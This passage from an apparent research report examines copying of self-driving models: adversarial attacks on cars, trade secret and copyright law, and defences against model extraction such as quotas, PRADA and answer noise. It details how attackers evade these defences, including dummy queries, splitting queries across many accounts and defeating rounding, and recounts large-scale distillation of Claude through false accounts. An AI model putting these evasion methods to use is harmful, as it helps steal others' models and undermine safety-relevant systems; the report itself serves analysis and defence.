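*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows changing patterns on a screen to lure it away from its route. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the method also worked well against a second driving model. The stronger version of the attacker has the victim's weights or a model that behaves similarly. The paper assumes that an attacker who knows the car's make and model can obtain its weights. Nobody appears to have published usable weights from a production car, so a faithful copy would supply a missing part of this plan.

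Researchers disagree about how often attacks transfer from one model to another. Cox and Bunzel say in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) that transferability between neural networks is typically high, but that the risk is hard to measure. Deng and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories, while networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, may differ more. If they are right, an attacker needs a high-fidelity copy to attack a steering network, but a public model may be enough to attack a sign detector.

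Some attackers don't need a copy of the model. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made detectors report large numbers of objects that weren't there, which could slow a system down. They used their own models to collect suitable objects from public images, then refined each altered picture by checking the target's output. Attacks on several detectors and on Google's image service cost less than $1 each on average. The method works when the target returns its list of boxes for each picture, but a car doesn't send that list to other drivers.

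### Attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car without access to its model. A larger test, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gave more mixed results. The researchers put stickers on stop signs and speed limit signs to hide them from four popular car models. They prepared the stickers using two public detectors and tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, detector and car, three times each.

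The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against stop signs on the same car, worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers on these attacks. But attackers would need only one combination that works on a popular car, so the low average should only partly reassure that car's owners.

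Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past its position, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. If a car gets ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time, the sticker works only if it hides the sign all ten times. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective. If the car detects the fake sign only 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of detecting it at least once in ten chances.

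But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed twice had sign memory. Another likely cause is that the public detectors differ from the cars' own. A faithful copy would remove that difference but not the effect of memory. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to include memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from the reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the detector. An attacker therefore also has to understand how the rest of the car uses the detector's output, and cannot learn this from a copy of the detector.

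The tests took place in sunshine on a car park roof, at 5 miles per hour, and measured only whether the car displayed the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test copies made from the cars' outputs. Testing such copies would show directly how much a stolen model helps.

### When anyone can download a driving model

A rival deciding whether to steal a driving model can now compare it with free ones. NVIDIA opened Alpamayo 2 Super to commercial use in August 2026, and companies can deploy it without further permission, according to the Polish report *NVIDIA udostępnia Alpamayo 2 Super* (PC Format, 2026). In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) listed the smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge among models that organisations can customise with local data and run on their own equipment. A company that starts from one of these models gets documentation,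 code and the right to sell the result, none of which come with a stolen model.

Training a small model from scratch has also become cheap. KE:SAI published its model with the code, the training recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures. The model has 68 million parameters and uses only a front camera and a few readings from the car. Training it takes less than a day on eight NVIDIA H100 processors, which costs under $600 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, the model did better than the much larger Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

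A stolen model is worth roughly what it adds to the best free one, minus the cost of adapting it and the legal risk. That may be close to nothing for an ordinary detector or a simple lane-keeping policy, but it could still be a lot for the network in a driverless robotaxi. Good scores in a simulator do not show that an open model can do that network's job, and there seems to be no public comparison of the open models with Tesla's or Waymo's networks.

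NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but kept the data and the training recipe, which suggests it saw the lasting value in what it kept. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run such models, so it can profit when other companies use them. A company that earns its money from robotaxi rides has less reason to publish its weights.

Open models also help attackers. If many carmakers build on Alpamayo, someone could prepare attacks on the public version and try them on all of those cars. Bouzidi and colleagues found that attacks partly transferred within one family of planners, which suggests some of these attacks might work. A carmaker that keeps its adapted weights secret would then get less protection from secrecy than one that trained its own network. The difference depends on how much the adaptation changes the model's weaknesses, which the carmaker can check by running attacks prepared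 on the public model against its own version.

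## Is copying a driving model against the law?

Whether copying a driving model is illegal depends mainly on how the copier gets the information. An engineer who takes an employer's secret weights breaks trade secret law in both the United States and the European Union. Someone who buys a car and studies its behaviour usually does not, unless a contract forbids it. The law is least clear when a customer sends a cloud service thousands of queries in breach of its terms, which is the case most researchers assume. No court appears to have decided whether copying a model this way misappropriates a trade secret.

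### What counts as a trade secret

Section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) applies a similar test and excludes trivial information and the skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work.

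Weights fit this definition well, because a company can show a court what training cost and how it encrypted the file. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists trained models among the components that can qualify if the owner can describe the secret with reasonable particularity. A file is much easier to describe this way than something like "our way of merging". The published weights of an open model like Alpamayo are not secret, but a carmaker's private changes to them may be.

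Hand-tuned values are less certain to qualify as trade secrets. Baidu spent months tuning Apollo's localisation filter and released it only in compiled form, which helps show both value and secrecy. But a rival could argue that such values are readily ascertainable, and point to how closely Zhang and colleagues recovered the settings of their own filter. Baidu could respond that their results on Apollo were much poorer.

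The outcome of a case can depend on who must prove whether the information was readily ascertainable. Under the federal definition, the owner must show that it was not, whereas in California the accused must show that it was. Toren (2026), in *Reverse Engineering, 'Readily Ascertainable', and the Burden of Proof*, points out this difference in a recent dispute, *Comet Technologies v. XP Power*. Better software may also make more information easy to find out. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer, told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), that courts will consider more information too easily obtained to protect, because AI can process large amounts of data.

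A labelling scheme, meaning the categories and rules that annotators follow, can also be a trade secret if the company keeps its labelling manual private. Anyone on the pavement can see a car brake, so its visible behaviour cannot be a trade secret. The rule that makes it brake may still be secret, but competitors are free to work it out from what they see.

### Why the route matters

Trade secret law only stops people who get the information improperly, whereas a patent can also stop a competitor who invents the same thing independently. The federal statute lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy and electronic espionage as improper means, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. A company that uses a model someone else stole is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the model was stolen.

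Article 3 of the Directive, *Lawful acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public or lawfully in their possession, provided they have no valid legal duty not to acquire the secret. According to one of the Directive's recitals, a contract can create such a duty, but other laws can limit what the contract may forbid.

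The Directive allows this freedom so that trade secret law does not create exclusive rights and hold back competition. American courts take a similar view. *Reverse Engineering*, a legal commentary, quotes the Supreme Court's description of the practice as an "essential part of innovation". But the Directive also says that competitors can now take some products apart so easily that their creators fall victim to "parasitic copying". It leaves that problem to national laws on unfair competition. Dubey (2026) describes the Directive as minimum harmonisation, which means member states may protect secrets more strongly, so the law on copying a driving model can differ between countries.

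### Following a robotaxi

A rival that records a robotaxi from a public road seems to be observing it lawfully under both legal systems, because the owner chose to put it there.

The main American precedent on the other side is *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970). Photographers had flown over a chemical plant under construction, and the court held that this was improper even though the plant was visible from the air. DuPont had not finished the building that would have hidden its process, and the court thought it unreasonable to make the company put up a temporary roof. A robotaxi company can't make the same argument, because it can't run a taxi service without letting people see the taxis.

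A passenger who brings sensors along is in a weaker legal position than a driver who records the car from behind, because the ride-hailing app's terms may forbid recording to copy the driving model. Both may also have to comply with data protection law if their footage shows identifiable people.

### Studying a car you have bought

A bought car is clearly a lawfully acquired product. Its buyer can tap the connections between its computers, record their inputs and outputs, and train a copy of the driving model on the recordings. But carmakers generally sell the car and only license its software, and software licences often prohibit reverse engineering. A buyer who accepted such a licence may breach the contract by copying the model. Whether the breach also counts as "improper means" under US law depends on whether the licence imposes a duty to maintain secrecy or only a promise not to reverse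 engineer the software. Someone who buys the car second-hand may never have accepted the licence.

EU law gives the buyer more freedom. A 2009 directive on computer programs lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program functions while running it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. The EU's Court of Justice applied that rule in 2012 in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. World Programming had licensed SAS's statistics software, studied how it behaved and written its own program to do the same things. This is close to model extraction, but with human programmers in place of a training algorithm. But it is unclear whether a network's weights are part of a "computer program".

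The law is harder on a buyer who breaks the encryption and copies the weights. Article 4 of the Directive, which Arcidiacono (2016) quotes, prohibits unauthorised copying of electronic files "lawfully under the control of the trade secret holder". There seems to be no ruling on whether a carmaker still controls a file stored in a car it has sold. The carmaker would argue that it kept control by encrypting the file, while the buyer would argue that the computer and everything stored on it came with the car.

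In the United States, the buyer is also subject to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing locks on copyrighted works such as a car's driving software. Exemptions cover repair, lawful modification and good-faith security research, but someone who bypasses the locks to supply a rival with the weights would struggle to qualify for any of them.

### Querying a cloud service against its terms

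Providers of AI models often forbid customers to use the models' answers to train a competing model, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that this customer differs from an ordinary reverse engineer because they agreed to restrictions and then ignored them. The firm says it is an open question whether that makes the querying improper.

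For breach of contract, the owner can normally sue only the customer who agreed to the terms. Under federal trade secret law, the owner can also sue a company that knowingly uses the copy. In a trade secret case, the court can award the owner's losses and the copier's gains, and can add as much as twice that amount if the copying was wilful and malicious.

The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Compulife sold software that produced life insurance quotes from a secret database of rates. Anyone could get individual quotes free on a website, but Compulife's competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days for their own site.

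The trial judge at first ruled for the competitors, partly because the quotes were public. In 2020, the appeals court told the judge to reconsider. It reasoned that looking up quotes by hand is unlikely ever to be improper, but using a bot to collect "an otherwise infeasible amount of data" may be (Crowell & Moring, *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets*, 2020). The court compared using the bot to the aerial photography in *Christopher*. After a second trial, the judge found the competitors liable, and in 2024 the appeals court agreed. According to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation*, the key fact was that they had taken enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business. Halligan (2024) notes evidence of damage, including lower revenue and fewer customers asking for free trials.

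*A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) criticised the first appeal ruling for expanding the liability of people who collect data from websites, when other appeals courts had recently narrowed it. But those courts were interpreting an anti-hacking law, so their decisions do not directly contradict *Compulife*.

The case fits a driving model badly in one way. Each quote came straight out of the secret database, so the competitors were reassembling the secret itself, whereas a detector's answers are not pieces of its weights. The comparison works better for a small model, such as a steering rule with three secret parameters, because a few answers determine them exactly.

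The amount of data is also a problem for an owner relying on *Compulife*. Li and colleagues copied street-scene detectors with 10,000 queries. One person sending a query a minute could do that in 167 hours, or about four working weeks, which is tedious but feasible. An attack with millions of generated pictures would be much closer to *Compulife*, so the owner might have its strongest claim against attackers who send the most queries. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

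In a more recent suit that deals with AI directly, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused its competitor Pathway of using prompts to extract secrets from its system. Kenedy and Rutledge (2025) point out that the law lets people take a machine apart to see how it works but not break in and steal the blueprints, and they find it unclear which of these is closer to what Pathway was accused of doing. They expected the case to depend on whether the prompts were "improper means".

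Distillation of language models made the question political in 2026. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is not itself illegal, and companies such as Waymo routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

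Even a clear American rule might do little to stop copying done abroad. The federal statute covers conduct abroad if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered it, and sending queries to an American server might count. But Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, expects US courts to find it very hard to deal with conduct in China.

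### Taking files from an employer

Employees usually owe their employer a duty of confidence, so copying its weights or source code for a competitor is improper under the US statute and unlawful under Article 4 of the Directive. The best-known lawsuits over driving technology concern this kind of copying by employees.

In *Waymo v. Uber*, Waymo alleged that a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, downloaded 9.7 gigabytes of confidential material, some of it about lidar, before he left the company (quoted in LexBlog). He went on to found the self-driving lorry company Otto, which Uber bought. Waymo and Uber settled during the trial in February 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million.

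Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, a former Autopilot engineer, in 2019 after he left for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted uploading Autopilot source code to his personal cloud storage but denied misusing it, and the two sides settled in 2021. Because both cases settled, neither produced a final judgment on which parts of a driving system are trade secrets.

In *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, CreateAI alleged that Bot Auto was using its secrets about sensors, decision-making and safety. CreateAI, formerly TuSimple, had developed self-driving lorries before it closed its American lorry business and moved towards AI-powered entertainment. Its former chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, founded Bot Auto to build self-driving lorries. CreateAI asked for a temporary injunction, an order to stop until the trial. A judge refused in December 2024, Transport Topics reported in *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal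 Victory Against Company*, and the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals upheld the refusal on 15 September 2026.

600 Commerce, a blog about Texas appeals, quotes the main passages of the judgment. CreateAI had shown investors the exact locations and types of its sensors in 2022, so the court thought that a sensor array on the outside of a vehicle "may be no more secret than side-view mirrors".

CreateAI also claimed its method of labelling road data as a trade secret. It had trained several convolutional networks, which needed workers to mark objects and hazards in huge numbers of images. Bot Auto used a single transformer network that learned mostly from unlabelled data. The court found evidence that CreateAI's labelling conventions were "of no use" to Bot Auto. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green", but the court did not accept such a broad similarity as showing that Bot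 Auto had copied the whole scheme (Brown, 2026, *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*).

The claim about backup steering failed for a different reason. Two companies may build to the same safety requirement, but the requirement doesn't specify how to meet it.

This ruling concerned a refused temporary injunction, so it did not decide whether Bot Auto had misappropriated anything. To get the injunction, CreateAI had to show that it would probably win and that it faced imminent harm that money could not repair. The appeals court considered only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion on the early evidence. The judges also doubted that the harm was irreparable, since a court could award a reasonable royalty. Brown warns that the case creates no general rule that obsolete technology loses protection.

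Its reasoning also does not transfer easily to extraction. A labelling manual written for one kind of network may be useless for another, but a model's answers can train a copy with a different architecture, as Li and colleagues showed with detectors. A defendant who had distilled a rival's model therefore could not show that the answers were useless just by pointing to a different architecture.

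All three driving cases involve former staff, and none is about queries. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describes such suits as a weapon against competitors and former employees. But lawsuits are poor evidence of how often each kind of copying happens, because an engineer who downloads files leaves a record on the company's servers, while someone recording data in their own car does not. An owner who suspected extraction would need evidence, perhaps from a watermark, and would then face the defence that reverse engineering is lawful. *Compulife* and *OpenEvidence* show that companies in other industries do sue over queries when they notice them. An owner who finds out late may still have time to sue, because the three-year limit on federal claims starts when the owner discovers the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

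### Does copyright cover weights?

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) points out that the US Copyright Act does not define "model weights". Courts have not settled whether the Act protects them. The code that trains and runs a model is easier to classify, because copyright has covered human-written programs for decades.

American copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets a driving model's weights. An owner could reply that its engineers made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training. The expense of training would not help, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright. A court might also refuse protection because the weights are purely functional, like the settings of a machine. A person does choose the values in a hand-tuned filter, but choosing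 13 numbers because they work best leaves little room for creativity.

Even if copyright did cover weights, it would mainly help against people who copy the file. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but lets others achieve the same result in their own way. A copy trained on the original model's answers has different weights, so its maker could argue that they took only the behaviour.

### What the EU Data Act makes carmakers share

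Trade secret law lets a carmaker keep information to itself, but the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires it to share some. The user of a connected product, such as someone who owns or leases a car, is entitled to the data the product generates in use and can have it sent to someone else, such as an independent garage.

The right covers raw and lightly processed data, such as speed readings, but not information that the maker derives from them with complex proprietary algorithms. In the wet-street example, it would probably cover the wheel speeds but not the forecast that a lorry might pull out. It does not cover the weights, because driving the car does not generate them. It may not cover camera frames either if the car is designed to process and discard them without storing or sending them, since the Act only covers data that the maker can readily obtain.

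Some of the data could still help someone copy a model. A record of sensor readings and vehicle movements is roughly what Zhang and colleagues needed to fit a localisation filter. The Act therefore forbids users, and the companies they share data with, from using it to develop a competing connected product. A rival carmaker clearly may not use it to build a car. It is less clear whether a software firm may use it to build a filter to sell to carmakers, because a filter on its own is not obviously a connected product.

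The maker can also insist on confidentiality measures before it shares trade secrets, and stop sharing if the user ignores them. It may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, where it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. Users may not exploit gaps in the maker's security to get the data.

The Data Act is of limited use to someone investigating a crash, who may want to know why the network misjudged a scene. The trade secrets Directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities, but lawmakers would have to write such a law for driving models. Fenwick's *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures* proposes that companies release only the non-confidential part of their crash-test data, or that regulators test automated vehicles themselves before deployment. By testing a car, a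 regulator could learn how it behaves without publishing anything about its weights.

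## Can query limits or altered outputs stop copying?

Query limits and altered outputs make copying slower and more expensive, but neither reliably stops an attacker who has suitable images or can open many accounts. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues noted that attackers can fool many published defences and that others work only under specific conditions. Both approaches also require the owner to control access to the model, which a cloud service can do, but a carmaker has little control over a car it has sold.

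### Quotas, prices and puzzles

The simplest limit is a quota on how many queries each customer can send. But honest use of a driving model can take more queries than copying it. Li and colleagues copied street-scene detectors with 10,000 queries, and one camera recording ten frames a second produces that many images in under 17 minutes. A quota low enough to stop such an attack would also stop a customer from labelling an hour of video. Attacks with generated pictures need millions of queries, but 30 cars with one such camera each would send a million in an hour.

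Raising the price causes a similar problem. At the lowest price on Google's prediction service in 2016, 10,000 answers would cost $5. Having people label the same road images would cost about $4,000, at an estimated $0.40 each. To remove the saving, the owner would have to charge at least $0.40 per answer. At that price, an honest customer with one camera would pay $14,400 an hour.

A service can also use a proof-of-work scheme, which requires the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives each answer. A typical puzzle is to find a number that, combined with the query and put through a scrambling function, gives a result beginning with 20 binary zeros. Finding one takes about a million guesses on average, but the service can check it with a single calculation.

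Suppose each puzzle takes one second. An attacker could get 10,000 answers in less than three hours on one processor. Twenty million answers would take 231 days on the same processor, or under six hours on a thousand. An honest customer with one camera would need ten processors to keep up, and every answer would arrive at least a second late. The service could give easier puzzles to honest customers, but it would first need a way to recognise them.

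### How PRADA looks for unnatural queries

*PRADA* (Juuti and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that tries to recognise attackers by the distances between the pictures they send. In many attacks, the attacker starts with a few real pictures and alters each by a fixed amount to find out where the target's answers change, so the distances cluster around that amount. An honest customer's pictures vary more naturally, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between them to roughly follow a bell curve.

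PRADA checks each account separately:

1. The target model labels a new picture, for example as a 30 sign. PRADA then measures the distance from this picture to the nearest stored picture from the same account with the same label. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels.
2. PRADA adds the distance to the account's list. It also stores the picture, unless it is unusually close to one already stored.
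3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA leaves out any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
4. It calculates how well the remaining distances fit a bell curve, using the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, *W*. This runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect fit.
5. If *W* is below a chosen threshold, δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

The formula is:

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ)² / Σ (*d*ᵢ − *m*)²

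Here the *d*ᵢ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *m* is their mean, and the *a*ᵢ are constants that reflect how sorted values from a bell curve are usually spaced. For five values, the constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. An honest customer's distances might be 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which give a *W* of 0.99. An attacker who mostly takes steps of 3 might produce distances of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 12, which give 0.55.

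Juuti and colleagues tested four attacks on a classifier of German traffic signs. With δ at 0.87, PRADA detected three of them, after 430, 550 and 5,020 queries, and raised no false alarms. It missed the fourth because that attack's large steps happened to produce natural-looking distances. Raising δ to 0.94 allowed PRADA to detect it after 440 queries. Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real pictures to altered ones. At that stage, the best copies agreed with the target on 32% of test images, compared with 62.5% for the best copy after about 110,000 queries.

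However, the higher threshold does not suit driving. To imitate a car approaching road signs, the researchers sent 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Pictures of the same sign are much more alike than pictures of different signs, so the distances between pictures do not follow a bell curve. With δ at 0.94, these legitimate queries triggered many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting, and a service that analyses driving video would routinely receive such sequences.

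### Natural pictures and many accounts

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries so that the distances between queries fit a bell curve. One of the traffic-sign attacks used 6,680 useful queries and would have needed 39,972 dummies to avoid detection. At Google's 2016 price, the dummies would cost about $20. Across all the attacks, the number of dummies needed was three to ten times the number of original queries. The real cost would be higher, because the researchers only calculated which distances the dummies should have. When they tried to make suitable pictures, several simple methods failed.

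Avoiding altered pictures altogether is easier for an attacker. Many attacks send ordinary photographs from public collections, as Li and colleagues did with street scenes. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PRADA on this kind of attack in *D-ADD*. They sent photographs of other things to a classifier of ten everyday categories, and pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. The attacker's *W* was only slightly lower than an honest customer's, and mixing in up to 30% of images like the target's training data made little difference.

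Mei and colleagues propose comparing an account's queries with the target's training data instead. For each class, their detector stores the average and spread of the features that the target model computes from its training images. It keeps each account's most recent queries and measures how far they differ from the stored values, class by class. If the difference is too large, the service returns random labels. The detector considers several queries together because a single odd picture may well come from an honest customer. It also adjusts for honest customers whose pictures differ overall from the training data, for example because of a different camera. Mei and colleagues report strong protection against several types of attack, with little effect on honest customers.

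This method assumes that honest customers' queries generally resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough suitable data would not need to steal a model, because they could train a comparable one in other ways. That argument may not hold for a rival carmaker with plenty of unlabelled road video, whose queries would look like those of any customer with a dashboard camera.

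Dividing the queries among many accounts weakens both detectors, because each account then provides less evidence. PRADA doesn't begin testing until an account has sent more than 100 queries, so 100 accounts could send 100 queries each without being tested. Together, those 10,000 queries would be enough for Li and colleagues' attack.

### Large-scale copying of language models

In 2026, companies that sell access to language models publicly accused others of copying on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using false accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June, in a letter seen by Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the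 Distillation Ecosystem* gives figures for the alleged Alibaba campaign. A later Anthropic report covered a longer period, according to radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 below |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 below |
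| These three together | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together.

These numbers help explain why quotas did not stop the traffic. In the first Alibaba campaign, each account sent an average of about 26 queries a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. At the later peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, the average was up to about 860 per account, which a quota could have caught more easily. Anthropic also describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

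Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the copying did not stop at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

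The accused companies have said little in public about these figures. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. His comments defend the method but do not address the claim about false accounts.

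Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's counts, and the company uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. There is some independent evidence of the practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The review supports the general accusation but does not confirm the number of accounts. Anthropic's counts of traffic also don't show how much that traffic improved the copies.

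A cloud service for driving models might be easier to police than Claude, which has so many individual customers that an attacker can hide among them. A company that analysed road video would probably have a few hundred business customers and could check their identities before selling to them. A rival could still buy access through one of those businesses, as the Chinese companies reportedly did through resellers.

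### Labels, rounding and random noise

A service that cannot tell who is copying can make every answer less useful for training, for example by returning labels without probabilities. This greatly slows attackers who calculate parameters but does much less to stop those who train a copy to imitate the model. Juuti and colleagues found that switching to labels had almost no effect on how often a copy agreed with its target, although it made the copy less useful for preparing images that fool the original. Mei and colleagues cite an attack that used only labels to produce a copy with about 93% of the target's performance on small photographs. About half of the 47 papers in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues include attacks that use only labels.

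Withholding confidence scores also takes them away from honest customers. The scores matter in driving because a planner should treat a 51% chance of a pedestrian differently from a 99% chance. To be useful, a detector must also return bounding boxes with its labels.

Rounding keeps the scores but makes them less precise. In the earlier braking model, a probability of 0.9 means that the weighted total is 2.20. If the service rounds to one decimal place, 0.9 could mean anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and the total could be anywhere between 1.73 and 2.94. But the attacker can adjust one input to find the point where the answer switches from 0.9 to 0.8. The probability there is 0.85, so the total is 1.73 and the attacker has a precise equation again. Repeatedly halving the search range locates this point to one part in a thousand in about ten queries, so rounding multiplies the number of queries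 by about ten but does not prevent the calculation. Rounding is even weaker against imitation, because those attacks work without probabilities.

Rounding the edges of boxes can make them less accurate for honest customers, especially around small objects. If the service rounds to the nearest ten pixels, an edge can move by up to five. Moving a box sideways by five pixels lowers its intersection over union with the correct box to 0.90 for an object 100 pixels wide, and to 0.60 for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide.

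A service can instead add random noise. Suppose the left edge of a cyclist's box is really at pixel 400, and the service adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. One answer may be 391 and the next 407. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* answers has an error of:

10 / √*n*

Averaging 100 repeats of a query reduces the noise from 10 pixels to 10 / √100, or 1 pixel. Reducing the noise this much for 10,000 images takes a million queries, which would cost $500 at Google's 2016 price, compared with $5 for one query per image.

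The service can stop an attacker from averaging out the errors by making each error depend on the picture. It combines the picture with a secret key and uses the result to choose the error. If the error for the cyclist's picture is −9 pixels, the service returns 391 instead of 400 every time, and the average of 100 answers is still wrong by 9 pixels. The attacker might change a few pixels in the picture to get a new error, but the service can calculate the error from a coarse version of the picture, so that nearly identical pictures get the same error.

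Fixed noise gives less protection during training. A copy learns from thousands of different pictures, and the errors are to the left in some and to the right in others. If the copy's loss is the squared difference from the target's answers, its best prediction for similar scenes is roughly the average of those answers, in which most of the errors cancel. To mislead a copy, the errors would have to be in the same direction in similar scenes, and honest customers would then get consistently wrong answers.

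### Answers chosen to mislead a copy

Some defences choose the noise to do as much damage to training as possible. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe a method by Orekondy and colleagues that alters the returned probabilities so as to distort the gradients from which a copy learns. In simplified form, the service replaces the true probabilities *p* with new ones *p′* that solve:

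maximise |∇*L*(*p′*) − ∇*L*(*p*)|, while keeping *p′* within a set distance of *p*

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which training on a given answer would move the copy's parameters. The owner has to estimate this direction with its own network because it cannot see the copy.

For the blurred figure in the earlier example, the service might replace probabilities of 0.70 for a cyclist, 0.25 for a motorcyclist and 0.05 for a pedestrian with 0.51, 0 and 0.49. "Cyclist" is still the likeliest label, so a customer who needs only the label is unaffected, while a copy trained on the probabilities learns to confuse cyclists with pedestrians. But an attacker can avoid this by training the copy on the top label alone. Mei and colleagues conclude that noise which preserves the label gives almost no protection against attacks that use only labels. Changing the labels too would damage the copy more, but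 it would also give honest customers wrong answers. Even when the label is right, the altered probabilities could cause serious problems for a driving customer, because a planner that received them would prepare for a pedestrian who isn't there.

Other defences answer familiar inputs correctly and give false answers only to unusual ones, an approach Diao and colleagues attribute to Kariyappa and Qureshi. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, the false answers made unrelated pictures much less useful to attackers, but attackers with enough familiar images could still train good copies.

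Honest users are little affected if they rarely send unusual inputs, but those are the inputs on which a driving model most needs to be right. The detector may rate an overturned lorry or a horse on a motorway as no more familiar than an attacker's holiday photographs. Mei and colleagues also warn that some honest queries differ more from the training data than attackers' queries do.

A September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, recommends a targeted version of this defence for language models, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. It also reports that the accused companies test answer quality to detect such measures, and switch automatically to another route when a service blocks them. An attacker who notices that one account is getting worse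 answers learns that the service suspects it, and can open another.

### Giving different accounts the same randomness

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so their owners can also make answers less useful to copiers by changing how words are chosen. Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. According to Diao and colleagues, it favours words that would increase a copy's errors, but it can also make the answers worse for honest users.

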